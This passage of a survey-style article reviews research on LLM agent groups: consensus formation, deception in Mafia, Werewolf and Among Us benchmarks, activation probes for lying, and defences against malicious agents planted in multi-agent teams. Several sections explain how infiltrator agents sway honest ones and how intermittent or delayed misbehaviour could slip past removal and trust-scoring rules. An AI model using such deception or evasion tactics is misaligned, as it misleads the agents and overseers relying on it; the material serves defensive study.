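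The group size needed for a fully predictable outcome ranged from two agents for Llama with one word pair to about 10,000 for Qwen with another. A trial with ten agents may therefore give mixed results for a convention that a thousand agents would adopt every time. A few large Llama groups never agreed. The equation explains this for "less" and "more", where both possible agreements are unstable, so the group drifts away from either.

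Group size can also prevent agreement when agents simply follow the majority. Ashery and colleagues cite work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Language understanding as a constraint on consensus size in LLM societies*, as evidence that language models can reach consensus without any reward for agreeing, but only in groups of limited size. A small calculation shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose 55 of 100 agents favour option A and 45 favour B, a lead of ten percentage points. Each agent sees this split and chooses again, picking A with probability

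½(1 + β*m*),

where *m* is A's lead, here 0.1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 1.5, each picks A with probability 0.575, and the expected lead grows to 15 points. If β is 0.5, the probability is 0.525, and the lead shrinks to five. The group can reach agreement only if β is above 1. If agents follow the majority less closely when they have more opinions to read, β falls as the group grows, and the size at which it reaches 1 is the largest group that can still agree.

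This seems to conflict with the naming game, in which larger groups became more certain of their choice. Flint and colleagues point out that in related work, the agents that failed to agree once their group passed a certain size could see the state of the whole population, while the agents in the naming game saw only their own recent partners. A naming-game agent considers five recent meetings, regardless of whether its group has 20 members or 20,000.

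### What the naming games leave out

In the naming game, an agent's choice of letter matters only for the match. Following a real norm usually means giving something up, such as a bribe or an easier way to do the job, so some members will resist the norm or break it in secret. Flint and colleagues used socially loaded words, but their agents still earned points only for matching. When they let agents add short reasons for their choices, larger groups still became more biased. They did not test whether a persuasive argument could help a minority.

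The agents in each group were also copies of one model, so a history that leads one of them to abandon a convention will probably lead the rest to do the same. This may be why a single committed agent could convert a whole group of Llama 3 agents. Neither study tested groups that mixed different models. Both also paired agents at random, whereas a working team has managers and close colleagues whose choices may spread further than those of other members.

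The committed agents could follow a fixed script openly because their partners had no names to remember them by and no way to warn other agents. A group that kept trust records might notice five members who never changed their behavior, but this would be poor evidence of bad intent, because a loyal member defending the original rule would behave the same way.

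## Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us: voting against a hidden minority

In the party game Mafia, also called Werewolf, the infiltrators lose if the other players identify them, whereas the committed agents in the naming game could pursue their aim openly. A moderator secretly assigns a few players to the mafia and tells them who their partners are. The other players, the citizens, know only their own role. Every day the whole group talks and then votes one player out, and the moderator reveals which side that player was on. Every night the mafia secretly choose a citizen to kill. The citizens win if they vote out the entire mafia, and the mafia win if they outlast the citizens.

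Researchers can calculate each side's exact chances of winning in the simplest version of the game. They now often use versions with more roles and more talk to test how well language models deceive one another and detect deception.

### One infiltrator and random votes

Suppose the citizens have no evidence, so the group votes out a random player each day. With two citizens and one mafia member, the group removes the mafia member with probability 1/3. Otherwise it removes a citizen, and the mafia member kills the other citizen that night. The mafia member therefore wins with probability 2/3.

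With five players, the infiltrator survives the first vote with probability 4/5. After the night's killing three players remain, and the infiltrator's chance from there is 2/3, so its overall chance is 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15. With seven players it is 6/7 × 8/15 = 16/35. Each day and night together remove two players, so for *n* players

*w*(*n*) = ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2), with *w*(1) = 1.

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives the same kind of formula for *m* infiltrators:

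*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) × *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1).

The first term covers votes that remove a citizen, and the second covers votes that remove an infiltrator. The mafia's chance is 0 when no infiltrators are left and 1 when they outnumber the citizens. If the infiltrators in the ten-member purchasing team could eliminate an honest agent after every vote, one infiltrator would win 25 per cent of the time, two 49 per cent, and three 71 per cent.

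An extra citizen can help the infiltrator, whose chance of winning is 3/8 among four players and 8/15 among five. Both games have two votes. In the four-player game, four people are present at the first vote and two at the second, where a coin toss breaks the tie. In the five-player game, five and then three people are present, so each vote is less likely to find the infiltrator.

Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, prove that citizens with no inspector cannot do better than voting at random. To choose the victim, all players announce a number at the same moment. The group adds up the numbers, divides by the number of players, and uses the remainder to pick who is eliminated. One honest player's random number is enough to make the result random, and the citizens can enforce the result as long as they are a majority. If the citizens adopted a cleverer method, the mafia could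 follow it too and would look exactly like citizens until it held a majority. The proof assumes that infiltrators can imitate citizens perfectly, which real players may fail to do.

### Why a small mafia can match a large group

Braverman and colleagues show that without inspectors, the two sides have comparable chances of winning when the number of infiltrators is on the order of the square root of the group's size.

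In a game with 100 infiltrators among 10,000 players, the first random vote has a 1 per cent chance of removing an infiltrator, while the killing that night is certain to remove a citizen. Each round removes two players, but only the vote can remove an infiltrator, so in percentage terms the number of infiltrators falls, on average, half as fast as the size of the group. When 100 players remain, about ten are infiltrators, and when four remain, about two are. From that position the infiltrators win three times in four.

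A mafia that started with ten members would have only about one left among the last 100 players, and a lone mafia member in a group that size wins about 8 per cent of the time. A mafia that started with 1,000 would make up half the group by the time 400 players remained.

Braverman and colleagues estimate from simulations that the mafia and the other players are equally likely to win when the number of mafia members is about 0.643 times the square root of the total number of players.

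| Players | Infiltrators for an even match | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 64 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 643 | 0.06% |

The square root comes from alternating one vote with one killing. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that if *d* of every *r* rounds are votes and the rest are killings, the break-even size is of the order of *R*^(*d*/*r*) for a group of *R* players. In a group of a million, that is roughly 100 infiltrators with two killings per vote and roughly 10,000 with two votes per killing. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (Yao, 2008) sketches a proof, but it follows the pattern of an earlier theorem that is wrong in the smallest case. For three players with one infiltrator, the theorem's upper limit on the mafia's chance of winning is 0.58, but the actual chance is 2/3.

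A group is much better off if its infiltrators cannot remove anyone between votes. Random votes alone would then leave the infiltrators' share of the group unchanged on average.

### What one inspector changes

Many versions of the game include a detective, a citizen who can learn one player's true role each night. Braverman and colleagues show that with just one detective in the game, the mafia must make up a constant fraction of the group, however large it is, to have a comparable chance of winning.

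Braverman and colleagues found that a detective helps more by identifying innocent players, so that they can work together, than by exposing the mafia. A detective can expect to live for about *R*/4 rounds at most, long enough to check roughly half the mafia. If the mafia is much larger than the square root of the group's size, the other half could still win after the detective dies.

In their strategy, the detective checks players at random while the group votes at random. After a set number of rounds, the detective privately sends each citizen it has cleared a list of the other cleared citizens, then asks the group to vote the detective out. When the moderator reveals that the dead player was the detective, the cleared citizens know that the list is genuine. From then on, one of them picks a player who is not on the list, and the others back that choice in an anonymous ballot. Citizens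 who were not cleared abstain from the ballot, then join the open vote against the player it selected. If the cleared citizens outnumber the mafia, they control the ballot, and they never vote against one another.

If there is one detective and the mafia makes up less than 1/49 of a large group, the citizens' chance of winning does not shrink towards zero as the group grows. In a group of a million, this applies to a mafia of up to about 20,000, roughly 30 times the size that would make the game even without a detective. With enough detectives, the citizens are almost certain to win against any mafia smaller than half the group.

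Discussion alone cannot achieve this, because an infiltrator can repeat anything an honest player says. The detective's list is different because the moderator confirms who sent it. A working team has no moderator to reveal members' true aims when they leave, so its inspectors would need another way to prove their findings, such as signed logs.

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives one example of copying that helped and one that did harm. In a game of Werewolf, the Seer (the game's inspector) announced that it had cleared one player and found two others suspicious. The other three villagers repeated the suspicion word for word, and all four voted out one of the two suspects, who was a werewolf. The Seer had not inspected that player, so the accusation was a guess, but its check of the cleared player gave the villagers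 a reason to trust the Seer. In Chameleon, which has no inspector, the infiltrator copied an innocent player's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent.

### Agents learn to play

In Hidden Agenda (2022), agents trained by reinforcement learning played a game of this kind in a two-dimensional world. They learned to form partnerships and vote without using language.

Experiments with language models soon included conversation again. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a game in which people locked in a house look for a key while one of them kills the others. After each murder, the survivors talk and vote to banish someone. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. It did not seem to act differently during the search, and O'Gara attributes its advantage to being more persuasive in the discussions.

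In Werewolf Arena (2024), models competed against one another and bid for the next turn to speak. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) points out that Werewolf Arena recorded wins and eliminations but not which statements were lies or whether anyone noticed them. A model that wins as a werewolf may be a good liar, or it may have faced villagers who were bad at spotting lies.

### Separate ratings for impostors and crewmates

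Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tried to separate the two skills in *Among Us*, which uses a text version of the video game of the same name. Five of the seven players are crewmates, who move between the rooms of a spaceship to complete tasks. The other two are impostors, who pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is watching. A player who finds a body can call a meeting, where the players vote to eject someone after three rounds of discussion. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting 50 time steps.

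The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, assigning models to players at random. They gave each model two Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A model's "deception Elo" depends on its results as an impostor and its "detection Elo" on its results as a crewmate. An impostor with rating *R_i*, facing crewmates with an average rating of *R_c*, has an expected chance of winning of

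*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_c* − *R_i*)/400)).

After the game, its rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *E* is its expected chance of winning. For example, an impostor rated 1500 against crewmates who average 1600 has an expected chance of 0.36, so it gains about 20 points if it wins and loses about 12 if it doesn't.

Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others. As crewmates, they did about as well as smaller models without such training. Newer models were generally better impostors, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found no similar trend for crewmates. In 400 separate games between two open models, the larger model, Llama 3.3, did better as an impostor, while the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate.

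However, the detection rating measures more than detection, because crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone. It may also understate differences between models. A crewmate is one of five on its side, usually alongside other models, and still has to persuade the rest when it spots a liar. Its skill therefore affects the result less than the skill of an impostor, which is one of two. This could partly explain the flat trend among crewmates.

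### Reading deception from a model's activations

Crewmates can judge only what others say and do. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether probes could detect deception from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. They trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Phi-4 to separate honest from dishonest text in other datasets, one of which used instructions such as "Pretend you're dishonest". They then applied the probes to the game.

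GPT-4o-mini labeled the game data by scoring each action for lying and deception. A statement counted as a lie if the player intentionally said something false. An action counted as deceptive if the player meant to mislead others for its own advantage, even by telling the truth, as when an impostor changes the subject with a true remark.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on material unrelated to the game reached 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. But the probes failed on a set of true and false answers to factual questions, probably because reading a false answer does not involve deceiving anyone.

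They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features that researchers can label. A feature labelled as promoting honesty reached an AUROC of 0.967 in the game. But when they strengthened such features in Llama 3.3 to make its impostors more honest, small changes had no effect and large ones made the model incoherent.

The score of 0.99 overstates the evidence that probes can detect deception. The labels for deception almost exactly matched the players' roles, and each player's prompt stated its role, so a probe could do well by detecting that the model had been told it was an impostor. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have relied on the words "crewmate" and "impostor". Detecting lies is a somewhat better test because impostors sometimes tell the truth.

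Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, found that a role can affect a model's language even without a reason to deceive. When they told six models to play werewolves but speak with a villager's goal, the models expressed more certainty and used more emotional intensifiers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) separates role from lying more directly by including crewmates who lie in its dataset. Crewmates rarely lie on their own, so the researchers replayed their turns with an instruction to assert a specific falsehood, which produced 1,616 examples.

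A high AUROC can also be misleading when deciding whom to remove. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of agents that use tools under pressure, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 57 per cent of cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 19 per cent when it was set to give them on 1 per cent. If a group expelled members after a single alarm, and false alarms occurred independently on 2 per cent of turns, an honest agent would have a 64 per cent chance of being expelled within 50 turns.

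The probe in *AgentDecept* read the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model reprocessed transcripts from Google's Gemini. A group could therefore try this kind of check on a member without access to the member's own model. Probes that were reliable enough could serve as the detective does in Mafia, but for now their findings are more like another voter's suspicions.

### Judging every statement

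WOLF, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, measures deception and detection for each statement instead of each game. It has eight players: four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer who can inspect one player each night, and a Doctor who can protect one. The paper does not name the language model that plays them. After every public statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and the other players record how suspicious they found it. Each observer's running suspicion of a player is 70 per cent the latest judgement and 30 per cent the previous value, so a suspicion of 0.3 rises to 0.65 after a statement scored 0.8.

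In the paper's 100 games, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. Under similar rules, villagers would win about 23 per cent of games with random votes and no Seer or Doctor. Even if the villagers had won all 20 undecided games, their win rate would have been 30 per cent, only slightly above that baseline. They may have done poorly partly because WOLF requires a majority to exile anyone, so a divided village can end a day without removing a suspect.

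| Role | Statements the speaker called deceptive | Average suspicion from others |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 71% | 48% |
| Werewolf | 76% | 53% |
| Seer | 74% | 55% |
| Doctor | 69% | 61% |

The Seer and the Doctor attracted more suspicion than the werewolves, apparently because they held back what they knew to avoid becoming targets. Suspicion of the Seer, the only player with verified information, averaged 57 per cent before it revealed its findings and 49 per cent afterwards.

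The paper describes the players' judgements as cautious but fairly precise, with about 72 per cent of accusations of deception correct. The counts in the paper give 77 per cent. But about 72 per cent of the judged statements were deceptive by the speakers' own account, so a player who called every statement deceptive would have been right almost as often. The players flagged 57 per cent of deceptive statements and 44 per cent of honest ones, a small difference. They did improve over a game, as average suspicion of werewolves rose from 52 to 62 per cent while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45 per cent.

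These results may be unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and says that werewolves deceived in 31 per cent of turns. The table of roles covers only 324 statements, and the werewolves labelled 76 per cent of their own statements deceptive. At the stated average of 32.4 statements per game, ten games would produce 324 statements, so some of the results may rest on far fewer than 100 games. The labels are also doubtful because honest villagers labelled most of their own statements deceptive, possibly because they counted any caution or omission as deception.

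### Results from 2026

The werewolf side still tends to win when models play without special training. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that werewolves won notably more often than villagers with every model and prompting method tested, although the models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, were already old by then. The informed minority has a built-in mathematical advantage, but the researchers think the gap was too large for that to be the main reason. They blame the models' difficulty in handling so much uncertainty.

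Training can reverse the result. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a model trained to infer other players' roles and influence their votes. The model played 100 games on the good side against each opponent, winning 72 per cent against Kimi-K2.5 and 96 per cent against the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Public votes removed between 62 and 91 per cent of the wolves, depending on the opponent. This suggests that weak detection in earlier experiments was not a fixed limit of language models, although success in a game the model trained for may not carry over to other groups.

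Win rates and the share of wolves removed don't show how many innocent players the group voted out, because a village can expel two innocents before it finds the wolves and still win. Neither Golechha and Garriga-Alonso nor Agarwal and colleagues give a rate of false removal, even though their systems recorded the votes. In a game with five villagers and two werewolves, a random first vote would expel an innocent 71 per cent of the time, so discussion would have to bring the rate below that to improve on chance.

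Detection may be hard to improve partly because model infiltrators seldom lie outright. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors mostly equivocated. They did so more under social pressure, but it rarely improved their chances of winning. Cui and colleagues studied 5,404 statements by 12 models in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Werewolves expressed both certainty and uncertainty slightly more often than villagers, so neither is a simple sign of guilt. Five language models acting as judges reached between 61 and 70 per cent accuracy. Cui and colleagues did not check whether individual statements were true, and they describe their findings as differences in how the roles speak, not as proof of lying.

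Most of these experiments compare models only with other models. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) adds a human baseline by giving transcripts of human and model games to the same detector and comparing how often it identifies the mafia.

### Skill at deceiving and the inclination to deceive

A model that lies as an impostor is following the rules of the game. The prompt assigns it to a side that wins by misleading the others, and all the players know that some of them will lie. A high deception rating therefore shows that a model can deceive when asked to play such a role, not that it would deceive its colleagues in ordinary work.

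Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that Among Us "requires deception to win", but argue that it is a reasonable proxy for situations in which an agent finds that deception would help it reach its goals. They also argue that deception emerges more naturally in the game than in other tests. They say that it is "surprisingly hard" to get models to deceive, and that most evaluations impose a persona or pressure the model into lying. Their prompt gives the rules and the objective, with no examples of deceptive play.

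The prompt is not entirely neutral, though. It includes instructions that impostors can perform fake tasks and must craft their speech carefully because everyone will vote on who the impostor is. A commenter on the LessWrong post added that the models were probably trained on a lot of text about Among Us, including that impostors are supposed to lie. The commenter suggested renaming the roles "role a" and "role b" and replacing "kill" with "tag out". If the models still deceived as much, it would be harder to explain their behavior as imitation of the original game. That result would still not establish whether the models are inclined to deceive, because their assigned objective would still reward deception.

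*Four Bridges* (2026) tries to measure the inclination itself. It gives one agent in a group private information and classifies what that agent does under several versions of the prompt.

The objection matters less for the design of removal votes. A group testing whether it can catch an infiltrator can take the infiltrator's intentions as given and ask only how well the infiltrator hides them. The games are useful evidence on that point, but they probably make detection easier in one respect, because every player knows from the start that the group contains infiltrators, while a working team usually gets no such warning.

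## Working teams of language models with a planted malicious agent

Language models can also work in teams to answer questions or write code. The members exchange messages and revise their work over several rounds, then vote on an answer or have one model combine their results. The team's layout determines which messages each agent reads. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, agents report to a parent, which sends a summary to the level above. In a fully connected team, every agent reads every other agent's messages.

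An infiltrator in such a team has a vote, but it can do more damage by persuading others. Suppose an attacker controls two of five agents, and the three honest ones know the right answer. The honest agents win the vote 3–2. If the infiltrators persuade one honest agent to switch, the wrong answer wins 3–2. If that agent abstains instead, the vote is tied 2–2.

Language models seem easy to persuade. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and each honest agent gave its private answer after every round. Without an attacker, 0.6 per cent of honest agents ended with the false answer. This rose to 44.8 per cent when one of the ten kept asserting it, and to 60.5 per cent with three attackers. A larger group gave little protection. On the same questions, an honest agent alone with one attacker adopted the false answer 45.6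 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent in the group of ten.

Much of this influence doesn't appear in the discussion. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer in private on 51.6 per cent of their turns but openly endorsed it on 19.7 per cent. Agents that still gave the true answer in private spoke against the false one on only 61.9 per cent of their turns. A team that expels an infiltrator late may therefore keep the infiltrator's answer, and its chat log will not show how many honest members have adopted that answer.

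### Blocking messages and removing the sender

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, check each message before other agents read it. Their score, A-Trust, relies on attention, the weights a language model gives to earlier pieces of text as it reads. The parts of the model that compute these weights are called heads. He and colleagues found that flawed messages drew more attention than sound ones, and that different heads responded to different flaws. The system works as follows:

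1. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message along with the task and the earlier discussion.
2. For each head in each layer, the system takes the geometric mean of the weights on the message's *n* pieces of text, (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_n)^(1/*n*). It averages the result over the layers, which leaves one number per head.
3. Six simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is factually wrong, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
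4. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message and records a violation against the sender. In borderline cases of factual error, another model checks the claim with a web search.
5. If more than 80 per cent of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries were violations, the system removes the agent.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a chain of four agents answering questions from the StrategyQA test.

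| What the attacker does | No defence | Blocking messages only | Blocking and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites messages to make the team refuse the task | 90.3% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Spreads misinformation | 74.6% | 47.2% | 45.3% |
| Alters a member's instructions | 64.4% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Inserts errors into a member's output | 62.6% | 40.9% | 39.7% |

Blocking messages accounts for most of the improvement. Removing agents made a large further difference only in the first row, where an attack succeeds if the team refuses the task. In the other rows, an attack succeeds if the team gives a wrong answer. The protected team got 36.2 per cent of questions wrong even without an attack, so those figures could not have come close to zero.

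The removal rule identified every malicious agent in every condition that He and colleagues tested, and it removed no honest agents in runs without an attack. The checks on individual messages were less accurate. In the StrategyQA chain, they caught between 82 and 90 per cent of malicious messages and wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of messages in clean runs. The removal rule is more accurate because it combines results from 20 queries. If an honest agent sends one message per query and false flags are independent, it will practically never be flagged in 17 of 20 queries.

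In the first row, though, the attacker tampers with a member's messages on their way to other agents. Removing that member stops the attack, but the team may lose an agent that did nothing wrong.

### Giving a suspected member less weight

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, set out to limit the influence of bad agents without removing any. Each agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. After every query, a judge gives the team's answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The new score is

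new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × *r*),

where η controls how quickly scores change. An agent that contributed heavily to a bad answer therefore loses more than one that had little to do with it.

When agents work without talking to one another, the system can measure each agent's contribution by its Shapley value, the average change in reward from adding its answer to every possible subset of the other answers. When agents talk, their answers also depend on who else was in the team, so a language model estimates their contributions from the discussion instead. Agents never see these estimates.

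Suppose a team of two honest agents and three bad ones answers by a vote weighted by credibility. Each agent's credibility score starts at 0.5, and η is 0.5. If the answer is wrong, the judge sets *r* to −1 and assigns a contribution of 0.3 to each bad agent and 0.05 to each honest one. A bad agent's score then falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.425, and an honest agent's falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.4875.

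| Query | Each honest agent | Each bad agent | Two honest agents together | Three bad agents together | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.500 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.488 | 0.425 | 0.975 | 1.275 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.361 | 0.951 | 1.084 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.927 | 0.921 | right |

After three wrong answers, the honest agents outweigh the larger group of bad agents. The bad agents cannot prevent this by praising one another, because the scores depend on the judge rather than on members' ratings, which EigenTrust uses.

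In the main experiments, which also had two honest and three bad agents, credibility scores usually raised accuracy over the same coordinating model without them. With Qwen2.5 agents on the school mathematics test GSM8K, accuracy rose from 65 to 75.5 per cent, but with one combination of model and task it fell by 7 points. Ordinary majority voting also did better than credibility scores on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were bad. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that bad agents sometimes switched to the right answer during the discussion, which helped the majority vote. They also suspect that contributions to mathematical reasoning are hard to judge.

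The method depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge with the much smaller Llama 3.2, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54 per cent. A better judge would help, but they point out that it might then be simpler to give the judge the task.

### Leaving suspects out of the final vote

STAR, a defence from Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, checks messages sentence by sentence. A language model decides whether each sentence is factually correct, gives its confidence between 0 and 1, and writes a correction for anything it considers false. An agent's suspicion score for the round is the sum of the confidences on its false sentences:

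Ω_i = Σ ρ_im, over the sentences *m* that the checker marks false.

If the score exceeds 0.3, the system adds the corrections to the agent's message before other agents use it. In one example, the checker accepted an agent's first two sentences and rejected the third with a confidence of 0.4, which was enough to make the agent a suspect.

At the end of the discussion, STAR counts only the votes of agents outside the set of suspects *S*:

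final answer = the *y* that maximises Σ 1[agent *i* answers *y*], over the agents *i* not in *S*.

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose two infiltrators and one honest agent they misled vote for D, while two other honest agents vote for A. D would win 3–2 if every vote counted. If STAR suspects both infiltrators, their votes are excluded and A wins 2–1.

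Luo and colleagues tested teams of three honest agents and two infiltrators on three question sets, using three models. They also disabled each half of the defence in turn. The averages below cover all the models and question sets, both when the infiltrators acted separately and when they acted together.

| Defence | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Leave suspects out of the vote | 45.0% |
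| Correct suspects' messages | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

Correcting messages helped much more than taking away votes. This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that honest agents often adopt a false answer that another agent keeps repeating. Honest agents may already have adopted the infiltrators' answer before the vote, in which case excluding the infiltrators does not change the honest agents' votes.

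STAR caught more than 70 per cent of malicious agents in every setting, but the paper does not report how many honest agents it wrongly flagged. Its checks roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

### Choosing an answer without identifying anyone

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, avoid deciding who is malicious. In their system, DecentLLMs, "worker" agents answer a question separately, and "evaluator" agents score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The evaluators exchange their scores through a protocol that handles Byzantine members, so all honest evaluators have the same set. For each answer, they then compute the geometric median, the point *z* with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' score vectors *A_k*:

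*z* = argmin Σ_k ‖*z* − *A_k*‖.

The answer with the highest combined score wins.

With only one criterion, the geometric median is the ordinary median. The example below uses a scale of 0 to 100, with three honest evaluators and two that collude with a bad worker.

| Answer | Honest scores | Colluders' scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70, 75, 80 | 0, 0 | 45 | 70 |
| Bad | 20, 25, 30 | 100, 100 | 55 | 30 |

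An average would select the bad answer because extreme scores move it a long way. The median selects the good one.

DecentLLMs chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult exam questions. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for systems in which a leader's proposal needs two thirds of the votes and 50 if it needs a majority. They did not run those systems for this comparison, but assumed that the leader would propose a middling answer that could barely get enough votes. The gap may therefore be smaller when leaders make better proposals.

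Jo and Park also tested a single question with eight honest evaluators and up to seven bad ones. The system chose a correct answer with six bad evaluators but the malicious worker's answer with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. This may be because colluders can give identical scores, while honest evaluators may disagree about an answer's particular faults, so their influence on the median partly cancels out.

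The bad answers in this test were also fairly easy to recognise, because they contained advertisements or altered numbers. Even so, the honest evaluators gave one incorrect answer a combined score of 83 and one correct answer only 56. Jo and Park consider the reliability of this scoring a problem for future work.

### Agents that misbehave rarely or wait

He and colleagues discuss, but do not test, attackers that behave well at first. They argue that A-Trust's records would expose even a short burst of malicious messages. The removal rule doesn't support this, because a burst of ten bad queries can produce at most ten correct flags in a window of 20, and removal requires 17.

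An agent that misbehaves on half its queries would also be fairly safe from removal. If A-Trust flags 84 per cent of its bad messages and 7 per cent of its good ones, about 45 per cent of its messages will count as violations. With one message per query and independent flags, it would reach 17 violations in about one window in 3,000. The system would still block most of its bad messages, but the agent could keep sending them.

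Credibility scores are even more forgiving. Suppose η is 0.5, and an agent has a contribution of 0.2 to each of nine right answers, then ruins the tenth. Even if the judge assigns it 90 per cent of the blame for that failure, its score will be about 30 per cent higher than before the ten queries, unless the score has already reached the maximum of 1. From that maximum, at the rate in the worked example, the score would fall below 0.5 only after five wrong answers.

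STAR and DecentLLMs judge each answer without using the agent's past conduct, so an infiltrator gains nothing by earning trust first. However, an infiltrator that escapes notice once can try again with a clean record. DecentLLMs stores signed answers and evaluations, which a team could later use to change its membership, but the scoring does not use them.

Some systems from 2026 address delayed attacks. In *DART* (2026), three malicious agents worked alongside 19 honest ones and began misbehaving only in round 30, some of them intermittently. The system combined a long-term reputation score with a check for unusual behaviour, and it isolated all three without removing an honest agent. The paper's post-isolation period starts in round 65, so the last removal may have come up to 35 rounds after the attack began.

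*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) sets each agent's initial weight to the square of its accuracy on ten warm-up questions, so an agent that gets 80 per cent right starts with a weight of 0.64. An infiltrator can start with a weight of 1 by answering all ten correctly. The system then updates the weights on a random fifth of later questions, which makes it harder for an infiltrator to behave well only on the questions that affect its weight.

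*DynaTrust* (2026) draws a jury from highly trusted agents to judge suspicious behaviour. When trust in an agent falls below a threshold, the system isolates it and replaces it with a clean copy. An infiltrator that has built up trust could presumably sit on the jury and protect an accomplice.

### The honest dissenter

An honest agent that disagrees with everyone else can look like an infiltrator. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes debates in which a minority had the correct answer but was outvoted. A defence that treats disagreement as suspicious could remove the agents most able to correct the group.

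*BlindGuard* (2025) is a defence that looks for agents whose messages differ from the rest. It flagged honest agents that used an unusual format or reasoning style, and it missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats.

STAR checks whether an agent's statements are true, not whether they differ from those of other agents, which should protect a dissenter as long as the checker has the right answer. If the checker makes the same mistake as the majority, it may mark the dissenter's true statement as false, attach an incorrect correction and discard the dissenter's vote. Longer answers increase the risk. If the checker wrongly rejected 2 per cent of true sentences, each with enough confidence to cross the threshold, a message of ten true sentences would make its author a suspect 18 per cent of the time.

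A-Trust has a similar weakness. On the researchers' own test data, its factual classifier flagged 33 per cent of messages that contained no factual error, so the full system uses a web search for borderline cases. A-Trust can also block a message for poor language even if the answer is right. In the clean runs where it removed no agents, all the agents were copies of one model, so those runs don't show how it would treat an honest agent with a different style.

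Credibility scoring can reward a dissenter if the judge is accurate. In the worked example, the outvoted honest agents lost much less credibility than the agents responsible for the wrong answer, and so gained relative influence. DecentLLMs goes further by having workers answer separately, so that no discussion can sway a dissenter. A dissenter's answer can win even if every other worker disagrees, provided the evaluators recognise its quality.

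### When most members are bad

An ordinary removal vote cannot work when infiltrators are in the majority, but A-Trust and credibility scoring still can, because they do not rely on members judging one another.

He and colleagues tested message blocking in teams of four agents with one, two or three bad agents. In a fully connected team answering physics questions, attacks meant to make the team refuse succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time with one bad agent and 28.4 per cent with three, compared with 94.6 and 97.2 per cent without a defence. These results are for blocking messages without removing agents.

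Ebrahimi and colleagues varied the number of bad agents in a team of five from one to four. On mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy with credibility scores stayed close to 31 per cent as bad agents were added, while accuracy with simpler methods of combining answers never exceeded 24 per cent.

Luo and colleagues always kept honest agents in the majority, including in a larger test with four honest and three bad agents. The formula gives an estimate for a team of two honest and three bad agents. If STAR catches each bad agent independently 70 per cent of the time, and the honest agents stay correct and unsuspected, it has a 0.78 probability of catching at least two of the three, which lets the right answer win the vote. With four bad agents out of five, STAR could at best produce a tie, because the experiments limited it to three suspects per round.

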